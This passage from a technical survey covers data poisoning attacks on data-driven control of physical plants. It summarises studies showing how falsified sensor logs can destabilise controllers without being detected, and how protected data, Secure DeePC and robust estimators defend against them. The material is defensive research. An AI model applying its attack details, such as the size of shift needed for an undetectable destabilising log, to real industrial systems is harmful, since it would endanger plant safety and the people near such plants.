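Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, mainly tested virtual reference feedback tuning. This method picks the controller that would have produced the stored inputs if the loop had behaved like a reference model chosen by the designer. Their adversary knows the design criterion but not the plant. It may alter all 512 recorded steps, within limits on the total size of the changes, measured by Euclidean norm relative to the true record. It tries to worsen the designer's criterion, not to destabilise the loop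 as such.

| Limit on input changes | Limit on output changes | Unstable loops, short pulse as input | Unstable loops, random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.78% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.56% | 88.9% |

Random noise of up to 20% of the input norm barely affected performance, so the harm comes from how the adversary arranges the changes. At most 0.2% of the loops became unstable in any setting when the input record was intact, so Russo and Proutiere recommend strict checks on the integrity of the inputs.

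The role of excitation is less clear. Russo and Proutiere prove an upper bound on the change in the controller's parameters, and this bound shrinks as the data become more informative. But even a small change in the parameters can make the loop unstable, and when the adversary could alter both records by the largest amounts, the random input led to far more unstable loops than the pulse.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who can change essentially the whole state record by any amount but leaves the inputs untouched. They prove that this adversary can make every linear feedback that the designer might choose destabilise the real plant. The adversary needs the log and must know that the designer will stabilise whatever plant the log appears to describe, but does not need a model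 or the design method. The falsified log fits another linear plant exactly, so checking whether the readings are consistent with one another does not reveal the attack.

The attack has to make the plant's dynamics look very different. Digge and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the attack shifts the apparent dynamics by at least 2. In the one-state plant, a shift of 2 would make the coefficient 0.8 look like −1.2 or 2.8. With any smaller shift of the same type, at least one controller stabilises both the apparent and the real plant, and the designer may happen to choose it.

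In a simulation of a four-state chemical reactor with a 15-step data log, the design software reported success, but the real loop diverged. The same happened with moderate measurement noise. However, the falsified states grew exponentially and soon far exceeded the real ones. An operator who knows the reactor's usual range, or roughly how fast it responds, could notice this without a formal test.

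Protecting the input record nearly eliminated instability in the first study but did not help in the second. The studies differed in their design methods and in how much the outputs could be changed, which was at most 5.7% of the norm in one and unlimited in the other. Protecting the input record is therefore not enough by itself to ensure stability.

Limiting the size of an attack does not determine whether it can be detected. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) gives an example in which the altered inputs have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so no test of the inputs alone can detect the attack. In a one-state plant, the altered inputs still drive the estimated effect of the input to zero. A test that also uses the states can detect the attack. With 1,000 samples, a regression F-statistic was about 233 for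 the true log and 0.15 for the altered one.

Russo also shows that the true plant remains compatible with a poisoned log exactly when the operator considers possible the noise that plant would have needed to produce the log. If the noise is Gaussian, every value is possible, so the true plant is never ruled out, although it may look very unlikely. If the operator assumes a hard bound on the noise, poisoning can rule out the true plant, and a controller designed to work for every compatible plant may then not work for the true one.

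### Two explanations for the same log

Shinohara and colleagues study what an operator can still guarantee when only part of the log is protected. They assume there is no noise. The inputs and some output channels are in protected storage, and the operator knows which channels these are. An adversary who knows the plant and all the data can completely rewrite the other output channels.

Suppose the one-state plant starts at 10 and runs without input. Sensor 1, whose file is protected, measures the state and records 10, 8 and 6.4. The unprotected file of sensor 2 contains 3, 2.4 and 1.92. Sensor 2 may output 0.3 times the state, with its file untouched, or it may output 1.3 times the state, in which case its true readings were 13, 10.4 and 8.32 and an adversary has lowered them. Both cases produce the same log, so a detector that has only the log cannot accept the untouched data without also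 accepting the poisoned data. For the same reason, it cannot identify which channels are false.

Adding sensors does not help, even if the operator knows that at most one file is false. When the operator knows how each sensor responds to the state, data from the uncorrupted sensors can override a false file. But here the operator has to learn those responses from the same files, and each file on its own could have come from an uncorrupted sensor with some unknown response.

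Some attacks can be detected. If the file of sensor 2 contained 3, 2.4 and 50, no constant multiple of the state would fit, and an operator who knows that the plant has one state would recognise the tampering. But the file would still be unusable. For any plant that fits the protected data, the adversary could have produced the entire difference between the plant's true outputs and the unprotected files, whatever those files contain. The unprotected files therefore rule out none of these plants.

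Unprotected data therefore cannot improve the worst case. Shinohara and colleagues judge each design method by its worst result over all plants that fit the data and all possible contents of the unprotected files. By this measure, the best possible method does no better than the best method that uses only protected data. This holds because the adversary can alter every reading in a channel. If it could alter only a few, the median ratio of sensor 2's readings to sensor 1's would give the correct multiple. The result concerns only the worst case, and an unprotected file that has not been altered may be very useful in practice.

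It is also impossible to certify hard limits on unprotected outputs. Suppose the output of sensor 2 must stay between −20 and 20, the state is 10 when the controller starts, and the log is compatible with sensor 2 outputting either 0.3 or 2.3 times the state. Its initial output could then be 3 or 23, and 23 already breaks the limit. The theorem assumes that the protected outputs determine the state and that at least one of them is nonzero at the start. The real plant may stay within the limit, but a design based on the log cannot guarantee this. Shinohara and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the stored data of every output that has a hard safety limit.

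### Secure DeePC

Uncorrupted live measurements can resolve the ambiguity. If the two sensors now show 4 and 5.2, sensor 2 outputs 1.3 times the state, and its stored data are false. Shinohara and colleagues use this idea in a controller called Secure DeePC. It assumes that the adversary has altered only stored outputs and that all live measurements are uncorrupted.

1. At first, run DeePC on the stored inputs and protected outputs alone, ignoring the references and limits for the other outputs.
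2. Add a small random signal to each input, and tighten the input limits by the size of that signal so that the sum stays within them.
3. Continue until the live inputs are persistently exciting of order 2T_p.
4. From the live data, learn the linear map that takes the last T_p inputs and protected outputs to the current values of the unprotected outputs.
5. Apply this map to the stored inputs and protected outputs. The result is what the unprotected files should have contained. The first T_p readings are lost, because no complete window precedes them.
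6. Subtract the reconstructed readings from the stored ones to see what the adversary changed.
7. From then on, run ordinary DeePC on the reconstructed log, with all references and limits.

With T_p = 1 in the two-sensor example, the map is 1.04 times the previous reading of sensor 1 plus 1.3 times the previous input. For the stored readings 10 and 8, it gives 10.4 and 8.32, but the file contains 2.4 and 1.92. Step 6 does not contradict the result that the corruption cannot be detected from the log alone, because it also uses live measurements.

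Secure DeePC requires the plant to be observable from the protected outputs alone. Otherwise, two different states could produce the same protected outputs but different unprotected ones, and the map in step 4 would not exist. The plant must also be controllable, T_p must be at least n, and the stored input after the first T_p steps must be persistently exciting of order n + T_p + T_f. Under these conditions, Secure DeePC matches model predictive control after a finite time with probability 1. This time is short because, with m inputs, the random signal provides enough excitation by step 2(m + 1)T_p − 1.

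The theorem also assumes that the optimisation has a solution at the switch and at every later step. This may not hold, because the first phase ignores the limits on unprotected outputs and could bring the plant to a state from which no input sequence satisfies them all.

An operator with uncorrupted live measurements could instead discard the old log and record a new one. Reconstruction is faster than recording a new log when T_f is long, because it needs less excitation. A scalar input sequence needs at least 2q − 1 values to be persistently exciting of order q. With four states, T_p = 10 and T_f = 20, reconstruction needs order 20, or at least 39 input values, while a new log for DeePC needs order 34, or at least 67 values.

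Shinohara and colleagues use these values to simulate a pendulum balanced on a cart. Sensors measure the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's velocity every 0.1 seconds. The stored log has 120 steps, and the adversary has falsified the entire velocity channel in a way that cannot be detected from the log alone. The velocity must stay between −1 and 1. The cart starts from a different random position in each of 20 trials.

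| Controller | Data it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised DeePC | Full log, including the false velocities | Diverged in all 20 trials |
| DeePC on protected data | Inputs, positions and angles | Followed the references but broke the velocity limit at about 5 and 15 seconds |
| Secure DeePC | Protected data, then the reconstructed log | Slightly exceeded the velocity limit at first, then respected all limits |

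The regularisation intended for noisy data thus gave no protection here, even though only one of three output channels was false.

The random signal in this simulation was at most 0.0001, and the input limit was 5. Such a weak signal is enough only because the simulated plant has no noise. With noise, the operator could no longer recover the map exactly, and errors in the map would enter every reconstructed reading. Shinohara and colleagues leave this case open.

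### Repairing new data with a clean log

Yan and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the stored log is clean but an adversary has altered the trajectory that the operator has just received. They want to recover the true trajectory before any controller uses it. The adversary may falsify up to s entries (single numbers) in the received trajectory, or all entries from up to s channels, and can falsify both inputs and outputs. The operator knows s but not which entries or channels are affected.

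Suppose the clean log shows that three sensors output 1, 1.3 and 0.5 times the state. Their new readings are 10, 20 and 5. The first and third imply a state of 10, while the second implies about 15.4. If at most one reading is false, it must be the second, which should have been 13. With only the first two sensors, the operator could not tell which was wrong.

For longer windows, Yan and colleagues start with an exhaustive search. For each way of leaving out s entries, the algorithm tests whether some weighted sum of the stored windows matches all the remaining entries. If one does, the algorithm returns that sum as the reconstructed trajectory.

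The true trajectory always passes this test, because the search eventually leaves out all the false entries. A wrong trajectory could also pass unless the data contain enough redundancy. The search may leave out s correct entries and keep s false ones, so as few as the total minus 2s entries may be both correct and included. These entries must determine the trajectory by themselves. Deleting any 2s rows from the Hankel matrix of the clean log must therefore leave its rank unchanged. For false channels, deleting all the rows of any 2s channels must leave the rank unchanged. The matrix must also have rank mL + n. Without this redundancy, an adversary can choose false values that make the search return a wrong trajectory.

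Yan and colleagues show that the condition on entries limits s to at most half the number of outputs, however long the window. A plant with three outputs can therefore tolerate only one false entry, even if the window has 300 steps.

In many plants, the condition fails even for s = 1. The input at step 3 in the table of windows has not yet affected any output, so it appears in only one row. Deleting that row lowers the rank from 4 to 3, so the operator cannot tell from the rest of the window whether this input is false. The same holds for every plant where an input first affects the outputs one step later. If the operator trusts the input record, the proof still works as long as deleting any 2s output rows leaves the rank unchanged.

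### Faster approximations

Exhaustive search soon becomes too slow. A window of 3 steps with 31 channels has 93 entries, and there are 129,766 ways to leave out three of them. Yan and colleagues therefore replace the search with a convex problem. Writing w for the received window, H for the Hankel matrix of the clean log and g for the weights, they minimise

‖w − H g‖₁

This is the same ℓ1-norm estimator, but it fits a trajectory instead of a model. It does not require knowing s. The solution is exact under the same null space condition, with honest and false entries replacing clean and attacked transitions. A simpler sufficient condition is that the false rows of H are linear combinations of the honest rows, and each honest row's total weight across these combinations is less than 1.

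The three sensors satisfy the first condition. Changing the state by 1 changes the two honest readings by a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the false one by 1.3, so the fit returns the correct state of 10. But if sensor 2 reported in units that doubled its numbers, the false reading would change by 2.6, and the fit would return 15.4, the state that matches the false reading. The exhaustive search would still return the correct state, because it only checks for exact agreement. The ℓ1 fit depends on how the operator scales the channels.

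When whole channels are false, Yan and colleagues also use group LASSO, which takes the Euclidean length of each channel's error vector and adds these lengths across channels. This favours solutions that reject a few channels entirely and fit the others exactly. For noisy data they fit, discard and refit, much as Kim and Lavaei do, but they always discard the s entries with the largest errors. They give no guarantee for this procedure.

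They test it on three masses connected by springs and dampers, a plant with six states, one input and three outputs. The clean log has 11 steps, the fewest that can satisfy the rank condition for windows of three steps. With noise and either one false entry per window or one false output channel, the reconstructed trajectories stayed close to the true ones, but the errors were larger with a false channel. In a noise-free comparison, the ℓ1 fit took about 15 milliseconds and the exhaustive search took 156. The ℓ1 fit averaged 14 milliseconds even with 30 masses, which have 60 states.

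### Why one problem is solvable and the other is not

The readings 10, 20 and 5 revealed a false sensor only because the clean log showed how each sensor responds to the state. Without that log, sensor 2 might output twice the state, and all three readings could be uncorrupted. The impossibility proof of Shinohara and colleagues uses this ambiguity. Yan and colleagues also state that recovery would be impossible if the stored log were not clean.

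A bound on the number of false channels is therefore useful only with a clean log. The operator uses the log to determine which trajectories the plant can produce, then uses the bound and redundant sensors to identify the true one. Secure DeePC allows every unprotected channel to be false and needs no such bound, because the operator already knows which channels are trustworthy.

| | Limits for unprotected channels | Secure DeePC | Secure data reconstruction |
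|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Unprotected outputs may be entirely false | Unprotected outputs may be entirely false | Clean |
| Live data | Not available to the detector or design method | Clean | Up to s entries or s channels false |
| What the operator knows about the attack | Which channels are unprotected | Which channels are unprotected | The bound s |
| Redundancy required | No amount is enough | Protected outputs determine the state | Rank survives the loss of any 2s entries or channels |
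| Exact result without noise | No certified detection | Reconstructs the stored outputs after the first T_p steps | Recovers the received trajectory |

Neither method covers an adversary who can falsify both the stored log and the live measurements, for example by controlling a sensor from the day it is installed. Shinohara and colleagues leave this case to future work. An operator using either method first needs one source of clean data, such as a log recorded and signed while the plant was under supervision.

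## What an error in the model does to the controller

A robust estimator leaves some model error e. While e is small, the extra cost of certainty equivalence grows only like e². But once e exceeds the plant's stability margin, the controller no longer stabilises the plant and the extra cost becomes infinite.

### A worked example

Take the plant

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

with noise of variance 1 and a cost of x² + u² per step. It is unstable without control. For a plant with coefficient a and these weights, the Riccati equation reduces to P² − a²P − 1 = 0, and the best gain is K = −aP/(1 + P). With a = 1.1 this gives P = 1.774 and K = −0.703. The loop coefficient is then 1.1 − 0.703 = 0.397, and the average cost per step equals P, or 1.774.

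Suppose the designer knows that the input enters with coefficient 1 but underestimates a. The resulting gain K gives a cost of (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.1 + K)²) on the true plant if |1.1 + K| < 1. The first four negative errors in the table are the floors derived earlier for one-step trials in which 5% of the records are false.

| What causes the error | Model error | Estimate of a | Gain K | True loop coefficient | Cost |
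|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 1.100 | −0.703 | 0.397 | 1.774 |
| Gaussian noise, Huber contamination | 0.066 | 1.034 | −0.647 | 0.453 | 1.785 |
| Gaussian noise, strong contamination | 0.126 | 0.974 | −0.597 | 0.503 | 1.816 |
| Noise known only to have variance at most 1 | 0.236 | 0.864 | −0.510 | 0.590 | 1.933 |
| Gaussian noise, starting states with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.270 | −0.137 | 0.963 | about 14 |
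| Stability limit | 0.902 | 0.198 | −0.100 | 1.000 | infinite |

An error of 0.066 raises the cost by only 0.6%, and an overestimate of the same size raises it by about as much. But if the experiment hardly excited the plant, the same 5% of false records can raise the cost almost eightfold.

The loop becomes unstable when the estimate falls to 0.198, because the designer then believes the plant is very stable and applies almost no control. Overestimates are less dangerous here because they make the controller act more strongly. The loop tolerates them up to an error of 1.34.

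### Why the cost grows with the square of the error

For a plant with one state, the excess cost of any stabilising gain is exactly

(variance of the state under K) × (R + b²P) × (K − K*)²

where b is the input coefficient and K* the best gain. With the estimate 1.034, the gain is off by 0.057 and the state has variance 1.259, so the excess is 1.259 × 2.774 × 0.057², or 0.011. The gain error is roughly proportional to e, so the excess is roughly proportional to e². Near the stability limit, the variance of the state grows without bound and the excess rises much faster than e².

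*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves the same for plants with many states. Here e bounds the spectral norm of the error in both A and B.

1. They bound the change in the Riccati solution P by some f(e), which is proportional to e when e is small.
2. The gain error is then at most 7Γ³f(e), where Γ is 1 plus the largest of the norms of A, B, P and K*.
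3. If this gain error is small compared with the stability of the best loop, the estimated gain also stabilises the true plant.
4. The matrix version of the cost formula turns the gain error into an excess cost of order e².

The largest permitted e depends on the plant. It is smaller if Γ is large, if the best loop returns the state to zero slowly, or if the state can grow a lot before it decays. One version of the theorem also requires inputs that can move the state in every direction without great effort, and cost weights that do not differ too much in size. Mania and colleagues point out that no single threshold works for all plants. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in b can make its estimate zero. The input then appears to have no effect, and the Riccati equation for the estimated plant has no solution.

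The proven thresholds are very conservative. In the example above, Γ is 2.774, and the theorem's bound of order e² applies only to errors below about 0.0004, although the loop is stable for errors up to 0.902. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) gives a simpler bound that depends on the plant only through the norm of P. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (Fallah, Toso and Anderson, 2025) uses a bound of this kind with a factor of 142‖P‖⁸. In the example, this factor is about 14,000, while the true factor for small errors is about 2.5.

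A different kind of condition uses the estimated plant, so the operator can check it. Newton, Balzano and Seiler (2026), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations*, show that a gain K designed for one plant also stabilises any other whose A and B each differ from the first by less than

1/(2c(1 + ‖K‖))

Here c is the largest value of ‖(zI − A − BK)⁻¹‖ over complex numbers z with |z| ≥ 1. It measures how strongly the loop can amplify a disturbance. For the estimate 1.034, the formula gives 0.186. If an operator knows that both coefficients are within 0.066 of their estimates, they therefore know that the gain is safe.

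When sensors measure only the plant's outputs, the controller estimates the state from past outputs and inputs. Mania and colleagues prove that the excess is again of order e², with even larger constants.

### Designing for every plant in a ball

Robust synthesis takes the model error into account when designing the controller. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* calls its version Coarse-ID control. The designer estimates A and B, finds bounds e_A and e_B on the estimation errors, and looks for one controller that stabilises every plant within those bounds and has a low worst-case cost.

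The stability guarantee treats the model error as an extra feedback path. The error feeds a disturbance of size at most (e_A + e_B‖K‖)‖x‖ back into the estimated loop, which amplifies it by at most c. If

(e_A + e_B‖K‖) × c < 1

the disturbance cannot sustain itself, so K stabilises every plant in the ball. Finding the exact worst-case optimum is computationally intractable in general. Coarse-ID control therefore minimises an upper bound on the cost, using a convex problem and a search over one extra number. Any controller that satisfies the constraints stabilises every plant in the ball, even if the solver has not found the best one.

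Let ζ = (e_A + e_B‖K*‖)c*, where c* is the amplification of the best loop. If ζ is at most 1/5, the square root of the cost is at most 1 + 5ζ times its optimum, so the bound on the excess cost is first order in e. In the example with b known, this guarantee holds for errors up to 0.12, about 300 times the largest error that the theorem for certainty equivalence allows.

Mania and colleagues conclude that robust design matters most when model errors are moderate and that certainty equivalence is better when they are small. The survey *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) gives an example of this trade-off. Even with data from 100 trajectories, certainty equivalence produced an unstable loop in about 10% of trials. When it stabilised the plant, it performed better than the robust controller.

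In the one-state example, the exact worst-case design also has an excess cost of order e². The largest coefficient in the interval gives the highest control cost, so for small e this design is the ordinary LQR gain for that coefficient. That coefficient is at most 2e from the true one, so the excess is at most about four times that of certainty equivalence. The first-order rate may therefore come from the proof rather than from robust design.

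### From the corrupted share to the control cost

Combining the error floors with these results gives a bound on the control cost. This derivation joins theorems from separate papers, none of which contains the full derivation for a contaminated log.

1. A robust estimator from N independent records has an error of at most e ≤ C₁ε^β + C₂√(n/N), with β = 1/2 or β = 1 depending on the noise assumptions.
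2. If e is below the threshold e₀ of the control theorem, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most C₃e².
3. Since (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y², the excess is at most 2C₃(C₁²ε^(2β) + C₂²n/N).

The second term vanishes as data accumulate, but the first remains.

| Floor on the model error | Excess cost that remains, certainty equivalence | Excess cost that remains, guarantee for robust synthesis |
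|---|---|---|
| √ε | ε | √ε |
| ε√log(1/ε) | ε² log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) |
| ε | ε² | ε |

All entries omit constants and hold only while the error stays below the relevant threshold e₀. If the error is C₁√ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data, the condition is ε < (e₀/C₁)², so a plant with a tenth of the threshold tolerates only a hundredth of the corrupted share. Ordinary least squares has a breakdown point of zero, so it offers no such guarantee for any positive share.

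The example shows where the squared relationship ends. With unlimited one-step trials, Gaussian noise and the median as the estimator, an adversary that controls about 39% of the records under Huber contamination, or 32% under strong contamination, can force an error of 0.902, at which certainty equivalence can fail. At about 41% and 34% respectively, two plants whose coefficients differ by 2 can produce the same log. No fixed linear gain stabilises both, so a more cautious design cannot help either. Digge and colleagues' attack on direct data-driven control needs a shift of the same size.

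The first step of the derivation also has to convert between two kinds of error, because theorems on robust regression usually bound the prediction error, while the control theorems need a bound on the spectral norm of the error in A and B. If the recorded states and inputs have variance at least λ² in every direction, a prediction error of r in one row means a coefficient error of at most r/λ. Across n rows the errors can combine to √n r/λ, and the excess cost then grows like n r²/λ². Weak excitation, meaning a small λ, can therefore raise the cost even when the fitted model predicts the recorded data well.

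Fallah and colleagues prove a bound on control cost under corruption for operators who pool model updates from similar plants. Their server combines the updates with a rule whose result differs from the honest average by at most λₐ times the largest disagreement between honest participants. With a trimmed mean, λₐ is of the order of the ratio of dishonest to honest participants, and the honest participants must be in the majority. For m_h honest participants, the squared model error is proportional to (1/m_h + λₐ²n) divided by the amount of data each one collects. This squared error carries over to the control cost.

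If the honest plants are identical, both terms vanish as the logs grow, because honest participants agree more and more closely. If the honest plants' models differ by up to h, an error term of order (1 + λₐ)²h² remains. This error comes from real differences between the plants, and dishonest participants make it larger.

Limiting the size of an attack gives a different guarantee. *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (2021) bounds the LQR cost using only the signal-to-noise ratio of the data, with no assumption about the noise distribution. The bound therefore also covers disturbance attacks that are small compared with the signal. Limiting only the number of steps the adversary may attack is not enough, because a single large disturbance can bring the ratio below the required level.

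### When the assumed share is wrong

When the log is contaminated, the ball used in robust synthesis must cover the error floor as well as the sampling error. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on ε, and the stability guarantee depends on this bound being correct.

Suppose the adversary controls 40% of the trials under Huber contamination and pulls the median down from 1.1 to 0.133. An operator who assumes that at most 1% of the trials are false adds a radius of 0.013 and designs for coefficients up to 0.146. The design software certifies the resulting gain of −0.073, but the true loop coefficient is 1.027, so the plant is unstable.

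With the correct bound of 40%, the interval runs from −0.834 to 1.1. The best worst-case gain is then −0.133, which keeps the true loop stable, with a pole at 0.967, but raises the cost to about 16, nine times the optimum.

If the bound is too high, the controller guards against plants that the data should have ruled out, and it performs worse as a result. Suppose the log is clean and the estimate is exactly 1.1. Assuming a corrupted share of 5% then raises the control cost by 0.6%, a share of 20% by 14%, and a share of 40% by 25%. Above about 41%, the radius exceeds 1 and no gain stabilises every plant in the interval, so the method returns no controller.

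The operator cannot determine the corrupted share from the data, so they have to get the bound from access logs, sensor audits or knowledge of who could have written to the file. If they have to guess, a bound that is too high wastes control effort, while one that is too low can lead to a false guarantee of stability.

### Confidence regions computed as if the data were clean

The standard formulas for the radius of the ball account only for sampling error. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* gives one such formula, which an operator can compute from the log. For independent samples with known Gaussian noise, the true matrices lie in a region around the estimate that shrinks as the recorded states and inputs grow.

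If we treat the rows as independent, this formula gives a radius of 0.27 at 95% confidence for the earlier log of 100 transitions from a plant with coefficient 0.8. Adding the forged row from 10 to −30 moves the estimate by 1.0, to about −0.2, but reduces the radius to 0.23. The radius shrinks even though the estimate is much worse, because the formula counts a large forged state as informative data. If the operator instead estimates the noise from the residuals, the radius rises to about 0.78, which is still too small to include the true coefficient.

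Robust synthesis cannot fix this. With no penalty on the input, the best gain for an interval centered at −0.2 cancels the midpoint. Certainty equivalence produced the same gain earlier, so the true loop coefficient is again 1.006.

A robust estimator also needs a corrected radius, because the confidence level claimed by the clean-data formula becomes less accurate as more data is collected. For the median of N one-step trials with Gaussian noise, that formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.46/√N. At 100 trials the interval is wide enough to cover the shift of 0.066 that an adversary who controls 5% of the trials can cause. At about 1,400 trials it misses the true value half the time, and at 10,000 trials, where it is ±0.025, it almost always misses.

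The bootstrap, which Coarse-ID control uses as a less conservative alternative, has the same fault. It simulates new logs from the fitted model with Gaussian noise, refits the model to each, and takes a high percentile of the differences between the refitted models and the original fit as the error bound. The simulated logs contain no forged records, so the bound measures only how much the estimate would vary if the poisoned model were the true plant.

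A method called "robust" may be robust only to sampling error. In *Robust System Identification*, Park, Hanasusanto and Li take the set of matrices within some distance of the observed matrix of average products of states and inputs, and fit the model that performs best against the worst matrix in that set. They prove that the set contains the expected matrix with high probability, with a radius that shrinks like 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes zero-mean noise with light tails. If an adversary controls a fixed share of the records, the observed matrix can keep a fixed error while the radius goes to zero. In that case, the set eventually excludes the correct matrix.

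A valid radius is the largest shift that the assumed share of corrupted data can cause, plus the sampling error. For the median with 10,000 trials and ε = 0.05, that is about 0.066 + 0.025 = 0.091.

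## Adaptive control when data are corrupted during operation

An adaptive controller keeps learning while it runs. At each step it measures the state, updates its model and uses the new model to choose the next input. A false measurement can corrupt the model and so lead the controller to drive the plant into states it would not otherwise have reached. Chekan and Langbort (2020), in *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)*, point out that this feedback might also help, because later measurements can correct the error if the attack is limited. Which effect is stronger depends on the rule that updates the model.

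### How an estimate drifts

Classical adaptive control deals with a milder problem, small disturbances that never stop. Much of the theory uses continuous time. Take the plant dx/dt = ax + u + d, where a is unknown and d is a disturbance, with the controller u = −(â + c)x for some c > 0 and the update

dâ/dt = γx²

To see why this works without disturbances, let V = x²/2 + (â − a)²/(2γ), which combines the size of the state with the estimation error. Its rate of change is −cx² + xd. With d = 0, V never increases, so the state and the estimate both stay bounded.

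With a persistent disturbance this argument fails, because xd exceeds cx² whenever the state is small and has the same sign as d. Since γx² is never negative, the estimate can only rise. Under a constant push d = 1 with γ = 1, it grows roughly like the cube root of 3t, to about 14 at t = 1,000 and 144 at t = 1,000,000. The state gets closer to zero as this happens, so the plant seems to be under good control. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) found the same pattern in a simulated three-state plant, where regulation was very good while the estimates grew without bound. On a real plant, the rising gain amplifies sensor noise and eventually makes a sampled loop unstable.

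### Four changes to the update

A dead zone switches learning off when the error is small. In the example, the estimate changes only while |x| exceeds some width Φ. If the disturbance never exceeds D, then once â passes a − c + D/Φ, the state settles inside the dead zone and the estimate stops changing. However, the controller brings the state only to within Φ of zero. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) proves for a design of this kind that the state and the estimate stay bounded under every bounded disturbance. The dead-zone theorem in *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) holds only if the actual disturbance level is below the level the designer assumed.

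The σ-modification adds a leak that constantly pulls the estimate towards zero:

dâ/dt = γx² − σâ

*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) derives, for a loop with some additional damping, the inequality

dV/dt ≤ −min(c, σ)V + σa²/(2γ) + d²/(2c)

The first term shrinks V in proportion to its size, so V eventually falls to at most the sum of the other two terms divided by min(c, σ). With a = c = γ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives |x| ≤ 3.3 for disturbances up to 1, and |x| ≤ 95 for disturbances up to 30. This guarantee requires the disturbance to be bounded. The bound on |x| also depends on the unknown a, so the designer cannot compute it in advance. Because of the leak, the estimate is no longer a reliable guide to the true coefficient.

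After each update, the learner projects the estimate onto a convex set known in advance to contain the true value, replacing it with the nearest point in the set. This never moves the estimate further from the true value.

Normalisation divides the correction by the size of the data. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, combine it with projection in discrete time. For the plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), their update becomes

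â(t+1) = Proj[ â(t) + r(t+1) x(t) / max(μ₀, x(t)²) ]

where r(t+1) = x(t+1) − â(t)x(t) − u(t) is the prediction error and μ₀ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. When x(t)² exceeds μ₀, the error of the new estimate before projection is exactly w(t)/x(t). A large state therefore produces an accurate estimate, and the accurate estimate lets the controller bring the state back. This mechanism fails if the disturbance can grow along with the state. Fisher and Annaswamy do not need a strict bound on the noise, but they require its tails to be no heavier than a Gaussian's.

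The stability theorem assumes that the unknown part of the dynamics acts only in directions the input can reach, and that the designer knows a suitable set for the projection. It does not require random test signals or an initial stabilising controller.

### One arbitrarily large reading

These theorems cover disturbances to the plant, but not a sensor that occasionally reports an arbitrary number. A calculation without noise shows what each tool does in that case. The true coefficient is 0.8, the estimate â is correct, μ₀ = 1, and the controller applies −â times the current reading. The last reading was 1 and the state is now 0, but the adversary makes the sensor report 30. All later readings are true.

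| Update rule | Estimate after the false reading | True states that follow |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model stays at 0.8) | 0.8 | −24, 0 |
| Plain correction r(t+1)x(t) | 30.8 | −924, about −26 million, then divergence |
| Normalised | 30.8 | −924, −739, 0 |
| Normalised, dead zone for errors below 2 | 30.8 | −924, −739, 0 |
| Normalised, 1% leak per step | 30.8 | −924, −1,023, 3 |
| Normalised, projected onto −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | −45, −36, 0 |

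In the third row, the learner attributes the jump from 1 to 30 to the plant and raises its estimate to 30.8. The controller then applies an input of −30.8 × 30 = −924, which drives the state to −924. The next transition appears to run from 30 to −924 under an input of −924, so the learner lowers its estimate to 0. The controller therefore applies no input, and the state decays to −739. Both readings in this last transition are true, so the learner's estimate returns to 0.8.

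Normalisation allows recovery instead of divergence because the false reading enters the denominator one step later, but it does not limit the first jump. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a normalising signal that also depends on earlier data, but it too is computed before the new output arrives, so a false output enters the numerator at full size.

The dead zone gives no protection here, since it stops adaptation when errors are small and allows it when they are large, whereas the robust estimators of the earlier sections limit the influence of large residuals. Projection helps most, because it makes the swing grow in proportion to the false reading rather than to its square. If the same episode occurred once in a hundred steps, the average squared state would be about 6 for the fixed correct model, 33 with projection and 14,000 with normalisation alone.

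When a small share of readings can be arbitrarily large, none of the four tools therefore bounds the state or the cost, because even the correct controller reacts to a false reading in proportion to its size. Projection still keeps the estimate in its set whatever the data are, and in this example normalisation lets the loop recover once the readings are true again.

Clipping large prediction errors to limit the effect of corrupted data can prevent an adaptive controller from learning if its initial model is poor, because such a model produces large errors even from correct data. Suppose no data are corrupted, the true coefficient is 3, the estimate starts at 0, the state starts at 10 and the learner clips errors at 2. The normalised correction is then 2 divided by the state, so it shrinks as the state grows. The estimate levels off at about 0.3 and the plant diverges.

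### Adversarial disturbances with truthful readings

A large literature called online control deals with adversaries, but mostly with ones who push the plant. *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) showed how to keep regret low in this setting by adapting the controller to the disturbances that actually occur. In *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026), the learner knows A and B, the adversary chooses disturbances of bounded size, and the sensors report each state correctly. After every step, the learner can therefore compute

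w(t) = x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t)

and work out what any other policy would have done under the same disturbances. For N candidate policies whose trajectories stay within a bounded distance of one another, and with bounded costs for moving between them, Xu proves regret of order √(T log N) against the best one in hindsight.

The calculation of disturbances depends on accurate sensor readings. If the sensor reports 30 when the state is 0 on the plant with coefficient 0.8, the learner infers a disturbance of +30 and then one of −24, neither of which happened. A controller that responds to the last ten disturbances reacts to these false ones for eleven steps.

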